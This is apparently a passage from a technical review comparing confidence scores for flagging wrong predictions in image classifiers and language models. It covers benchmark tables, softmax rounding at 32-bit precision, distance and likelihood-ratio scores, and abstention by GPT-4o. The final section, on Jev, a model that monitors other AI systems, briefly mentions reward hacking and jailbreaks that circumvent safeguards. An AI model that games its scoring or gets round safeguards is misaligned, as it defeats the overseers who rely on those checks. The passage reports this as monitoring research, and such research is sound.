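In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on images of colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal organs, chests, breasts and retinas. They trained every network with dropout so that a benefit of dropout training would not be mistaken for a benefit of the score. During testing, they switched dropout on only for the Monte Carlo scores. They repeated the training five times for most methods.

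None of the newer methods consistently beat the softmax baseline. AUROC_f was above 0.75 on every dataset, so the scores were informative. But at a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct predictions, the share of wrong predictions that also passed was very high on most datasets.

TrustScore did well on some datasets and much worse on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes were less clearly separated in the network's features. Ensembles of three networks raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%, but did not consistently improve the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot reported a more favourable result for ensembles, but they measured the gap to a perfect ordering, which also depends on accuracy.

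FD-Shifts, the benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues published with their definition, added distribution shift. It tested twelve scores with convolutional networks and nine with vision transformers, on six datasets. The next table shows some of the results with convolutional networks, as AURC multiplied by 1,000. Lower values are better.

| Test images | Softmax | Softmax averaged over dropout runs | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers reservation | DeVries and Taylor |
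|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar sites | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 |
| iWildCam, other sites | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 88.8 | 100 |
| CAMELYON-17, familiar hospitals | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 |
| CAMELYON-17, another hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 218 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 97.5 |

Each learned score does well on some datasets and poorly on others, which a test on CIFAR-10 alone would not show. DeVries and Taylor's method ranks first by a small margin on clean CIFAR-10, but its AURC on familiar tissue images is more than three times that of the softmax baseline. DeepGamblers' reservation score is the best of the five on those images but much worse than softmax on images from another hospital. ConfidNet beats softmax on both tissue tests, but its AURC on wildlife photographs is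 more than twice softmax's.

Dropout was also unreliable. With a vision transformer on CAMELYON-17, averaging over dropout runs improved AURC from 0.09 to 0.05 at familiar hospitals but worsened it from 62.5 to 304 at an unfamiliar one. The tests also gave little support to the theory about types of uncertainty. As the theory predicts, expected entropy generally did better than mutual information on familiar images, but mutual information had no corresponding advantage under shift.

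Distance scores did best when the test included new classes. This table compares two scores for the vision transformer:

| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, other sites | 70.6 | 170 |
| BREEDS, unseen variants of each class | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet as new classes | 208 | 185 |
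| CIFAR-10, with house numbers as new classes | 404 | 410 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that methods from out-of-distribution detection do best mainly on new classes in a different context, and that the softmax baselines are better under covariate shift. However, the Mahalanobis score also beats softmax when the new classes for CIFAR-100 come from CIFAR-10, which they count as a change of object within the same context. And on house numbers, the most distant images in the table, the Mahalanobis score is slightly worse than softmax, while the maximum logit is slightly better, at 401.

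The values for house numbers are high because these images outnumber the correct predictions by almost three to one. Even a perfect ordering would give about 397, and random scores about 745. All three scores therefore separate the house numbers from correct predictions almost perfectly, and the differences between them matter little.

### Softmax values that round to 1

Jaeger and colleagues also found that the softmax baseline often looks worse than it is because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. The highest softmax value therefore rounds to exactly 1 when the other classes' combined probability is less than about half that gap, or 3 × 10⁻⁸. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, this happens once the highest logit leads by about 17, compared with about 8 in 16-bit precision and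 about 37 in 64-bit precision.

Suppose two predictions have leads of 18 and 25. Their estimated probabilities of error are 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, which differ by a factor of about 1,000. In 32-bit precision, both scores round to 1, so no threshold can separate the two predictions.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Scores affected at 32 bits | AUROC_f, 16 bits | AUROC_f, 32 bits | AUROC_f, 64 bits |
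|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 94.35% | 1.5% | 91.98 | 93.73 | 93.73 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.76% | 81.8% | 69.30 | 85.85 | 94.90 |
| Transformer, BREEDS | 97.92% | 52.6% | 72.65 | 88.88 | 94.35 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 91.62% | 30.3% | 79.29 | 90.10 | 90.29 |

The fault hardly affects the convolutional network at 32 bits, but the transformer, which is more accurate and more confident, loses nine points of AUROC_f on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the fault affects almost a third of the scores but barely lowers AUROC_f, presumably because nearly all of those predictions are correct and the order among correct predictions doesn't affect the metric.

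Rounding can reverse a comparison between scores. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the transformer's Mahalanobis score has an AURC of 1.48 (again multiplied by 1,000). It would beat the softmax baseline computed at 32 bits (3.48), but it loses to the same baseline computed at 64 bits (0.95). Readers should therefore check the precision before accepting a paper's claim that a new score beats softmax on a highly accurate transformer.

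Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a constant before applying the softmax. Division can change the ranking, as an earlier example showed. Another remedy follows from the softmax formula. The log-odds of the top class,

−ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z₁), summed over all classes except the top one,

rank inputs exactly as the maximum softmax response does, but they keep growing with the lead instead of stopping at 1. In the example, they are 18 and 25. If the runner-up dominates the sum, they are nearly equal to the logit margin, which is also unaffected by the rounding.

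### Likelihood-ratio scores under covariate shift

Heng and Soh present the clearest challenge to the softmax baseline. They argue that the ideal score is a likelihood ratio, and they propose two new distance scores based on this argument. One, described earlier, compares the distances to the nearest correctly classified and misclassified training examples. The other computes a Mahalanobis score from each group of examples and subtracts the misclassified group's score from the correctly classified group's. They also add each distance score to the logit margin, weighted so that the two terms have similar magnitudes.

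A version of CLIP classified images from ImageNet and six shifted variants, including sketches, paintings and corrupted images. EVA, an image classifier trained on labelled examples, was used in four of these tests. The shifted test sets also contained ordinary ImageNet photographs. In a language test, DistilBERT classified Amazon reviews.

The table gives normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and averages 1 for random scores.

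| Score | CLIP, average of 7 tests | EVA, average of 4 tests | DistilBERT, shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax response | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Maximum logit | 0.440 | 0.372 | 0.416 |
| Energy | 1.15 | 0.573 | 0.428 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.569 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Logit margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Mahalanobis difference | 0.276 | 0.180 | 0.422 |
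| Nearest-neighbour ratio | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Mahalanobis difference + margin | 0.177 | 0.157 | 0.401 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio + margin | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

The older distance scores do worse than softmax in all three columns, as they did under covariate shift in FD-Shifts. Comparing correct with misclassified examples makes them much better. But on images, the logit margin alone gives most of the improvement over softmax, and it requires only one subtraction and no training examples. On EVA, the margin lowers the value from 0.264 to 0.172, and adding the Mahalanobis difference lowers it only to 0.157.

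On Amazon reviews, the margin is slightly worse than softmax. Adding the Mahalanobis difference to the softmax score gives the best result, 0.387, a small gain over softmax alone.

The margin's advantage on CLIP may be partly due to a weak baseline. The "softmax" entry is MCM, which applies a softmax to CLIP's image–text similarities. Unlike the margin's ranking, MCM's ranking depends on how strongly the similarities are scaled first. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, MCM and the maximum logit have the same AURC, 0.0908, compared with 0.0483 for the margin. One would expect this from weak scaling, because a nearly flat softmax ranks inputs by how far the highest similarity exceeds the average and ignores how close the runner-up is.

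Nguyen and colleagues provide separate evidence that scaling matters. They tested CLIP on ImageNet with an ordinary softmax and with ODIN, which in their setup divides the logits by 1,000 before applying the softmax. With a transformer as CLIP's image network, AUROC_f fell from 79.4% with the ordinary softmax to 70.5% with ODIN.

The new distance scores need labelled examples, though not many. With 0.1% of ImageNet's training images, roughly one per class, the nearest-neighbour ratio plus margin had an AURC of 0.0481, about the same as the margin alone. The AURC fell to 0.0458 with 1% of the images and to 0.0398 with all of them.

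### Larger and smaller tests from 2026

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared their own score, CANARY, with 19 others. They used five ImageNet classifiers, each tested on 77 shifted test sets: 75 of corrupted images, one of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, and one of paintings, drawings and other renditions. The table gives excess AURC, averaged over the 77 sets and multiplied by 1,000.

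| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax response | 58.2 | 61.4 | 87.5 |
| Maximum logit | 84.7 | 89.7 | 123.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 320.1 | 77.6 | 109.7 |
| TrustScore | 69.3 | 62.7 | 89.6 |
| SIRC, residual version | 60.1 | 59.3 | 83.1 |
| CANARY | 57.8 | 56.9 | 78.0 |

On these three networks, the only scores that beat softmax on average combine it with a second signal. SIRC adds a measure of how unusual an input's features are overall. CANARY removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training examples vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest correctly classified example of the predicted class. It combines this distance with the softmax score, using a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

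Shin and Kim exclude the main directions of variation because these mostly separate the classes, so a distance along them largely repeats the softmax score. Distance along the remaining directions can show that an input is unusual for its predicted class even when the classifier is confident. The method misses a shifted image if its features look entirely typical of the wrong class.

CANARY matched or beat softmax on 382 of the 385 combinations of classifier and test set. The three losses were tiny, but the gains were often tiny too. Average AUROC_f rose from 85.37% to 85.45% on ViT-B/16 and from 83.18% to 84.06% on EfficientNet-B4. Shin and Kim found larger gains where softmax ranked predictions poorly, so a test on ordinary images gives some indication of whether the method is worth adding.

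The comparison did not include the logit margin. The most similar score it included is fDBD, which is based on the distance from an input's features to the classifier's decision boundaries. If a network's last layer is linear, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their logits divided by a constant for that pair. fDBD did worse than softmax on the ImageNet networks in the table, but on corrupted CIFAR-100 images it beat both softmax and CANARY, raising AUROC_f from 79.15% to 80.07% on one network and from 78.71% to 79.96% on another.

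Combining scores can also give a worse result than using the best one alone. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured each image's distance to the average features of its predicted class. AUROC_f was 92.3% for both softmax and entropy, 82.2% for the distance, and 88.1% for a logistic regression on all three. The regression was fitted to predict the probability of an error rather than to rank images, whereas Shin and Kim chose their weight to maximise AUROC_f.

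The distance signal also reduced the share of images that the system could accept under a guaranteed risk ceiling. With a 5% ceiling and 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-signal combination accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, no threshold met the ceiling for either the combination or the distance alone. The experiment used one network, one training run and no shifted images, so it adds only modestly to the evidence.

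No stand-alone score has consistently outperformed maximum softmax response across datasets and networks, and distance scores from out-of-distribution detection still tend to perform worse on known classes. But softmax is no longer the best available choice for image classifiers. The logit margin was clearly better on EVA, and well-designed combinations improve on softmax with little risk. A direct comparison of the margin, the likelihood-ratio scores and CANARY on the same networks, with softmax computed at 64-bit precision, would show which to prefer.

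### Concept-based scores for vision-language models

The two scores of Nguyen and colleagues count how many of the visual attributes that best fit the image belong to the predicted class. One score counts these attributes equally, and the other gives more weight to the best-fitting ones. The attributes came from the language model GPT-3.5, and neither score requires training CLIP.

Two baselines help show where the gains come from. Ordinary CLIP compares the image with class names. DescCLIP uses the attributes too, but averages their fit for each class and then applies a softmax. The table gives results for CLIP with a transformer as its image network. The false positive rate is measured at a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions.

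| Data | Method | AUROC_f | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | class names, softmax | 79.4% | 72.9% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet | DescCLIP, softmax | 80.8% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| ImageNet | attribute count | 80.8% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet | weighted count | 80.9% | 71.7% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | class names, softmax | 88.9% | 58.7% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | DescCLIP, softmax | 89.3% | 58.8% | 88.8% |
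| CIFAR-10 | attribute count | 87.3% | 50.5% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | weighted count | 89.0% | 52.7% | 90.0% |

On ImageNet, the attribute count reduces the false positive rate by 3.7 points compared with class names and by 2.1 points compared with DescCLIP. Almost all of the gain in AUROC_f comes from describing the classes by attributes, and a softmax does nearly as well with those descriptions. On CIFAR-10, the count gives a much lower false positive rate at this one threshold but a worse ranking overall. Nguyen and colleagues report a larger reduction of 9% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

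A user can also see which attributes led to a low score, for example when half of the best-fitting attributes belong to camels and half to horses. However, about 70% of wrong predictions on ImageNet still pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct ones.

### Confidence in language models

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions gives each option a probability, so the maximum softmax response can also be used as its confidence score. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into four-option questions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 63.7% of 1,000 questions correctly. On a separate 1,000 questions, the rescaled probability of its chosen option had an AUROC_f of 0.90, comparable to those of the image classifiers above.

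The models also rated their answers in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated correct from wrong answers less well than the probabilities did.

The researchers then added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Silent failures fell from 36.3% of all questions to 13.4%, but accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

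A threshold on the probabilities would probably have done better. If the AUROC_f of 0.90 also holds for these 1,000 questions, accepting the highest-scoring original answers at the same coverage of 43.4% would leave at most about 8% of all questions as silent failures. Accuracy among accepted answers would then be at least 80%. The model's own abstentions followed its confidence only loosely. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%, with a gradual transition on either side.

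Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, using a confidence score based on the evidence instead of the answer's probability. A second model estimates how strongly the evidence supports and contradicts each critical condition of a claim. The score is the largest absolute difference between the two estimates for any condition. They report that accuracy varied only modestly between language models, while abstaining when the score was low substantially reduced the error rate at moderate coverage.

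Taking the largest difference can produce a confidence score that may reveal little about whether the label is right. Suppose a claim has two critical conditions, and the evidence strongly supports the first but doesn't address the second. The system labels the claim "insufficient evidence", yet its confidence is high because the score measures how clear the evidence is on the first condition alone.

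*Just Ask Jev* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the question. It tests Jev, a language model that detects failures in the behaviour of other AI systems. When Jev chooses between K options, its confidence is almost exactly (K·p − 1)/(K − 1), where p is the highest probability. For a fixed K, this formula ranks decisions in the same order as the maximum softmax response. On 9,979 decisions, of which 81.4% were correct, the confidence score had an AUROC_f of 0.745.

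Results varied widely by type of failure. AUROC_f was 0.878 for reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and 0.846 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that circumvent a model's safeguards. For social bias it was 0.355, so wrong decisions usually had higher confidence than correct ones. The most confident tenth of the social bias decisions were all wrong. The general question Jev was asked did not describe social bias as a failure. Jev's probabilities therefore measured confidence about something other than the label used to grade it, and raising the threshold would have removed more correct decisions than wrong ones.
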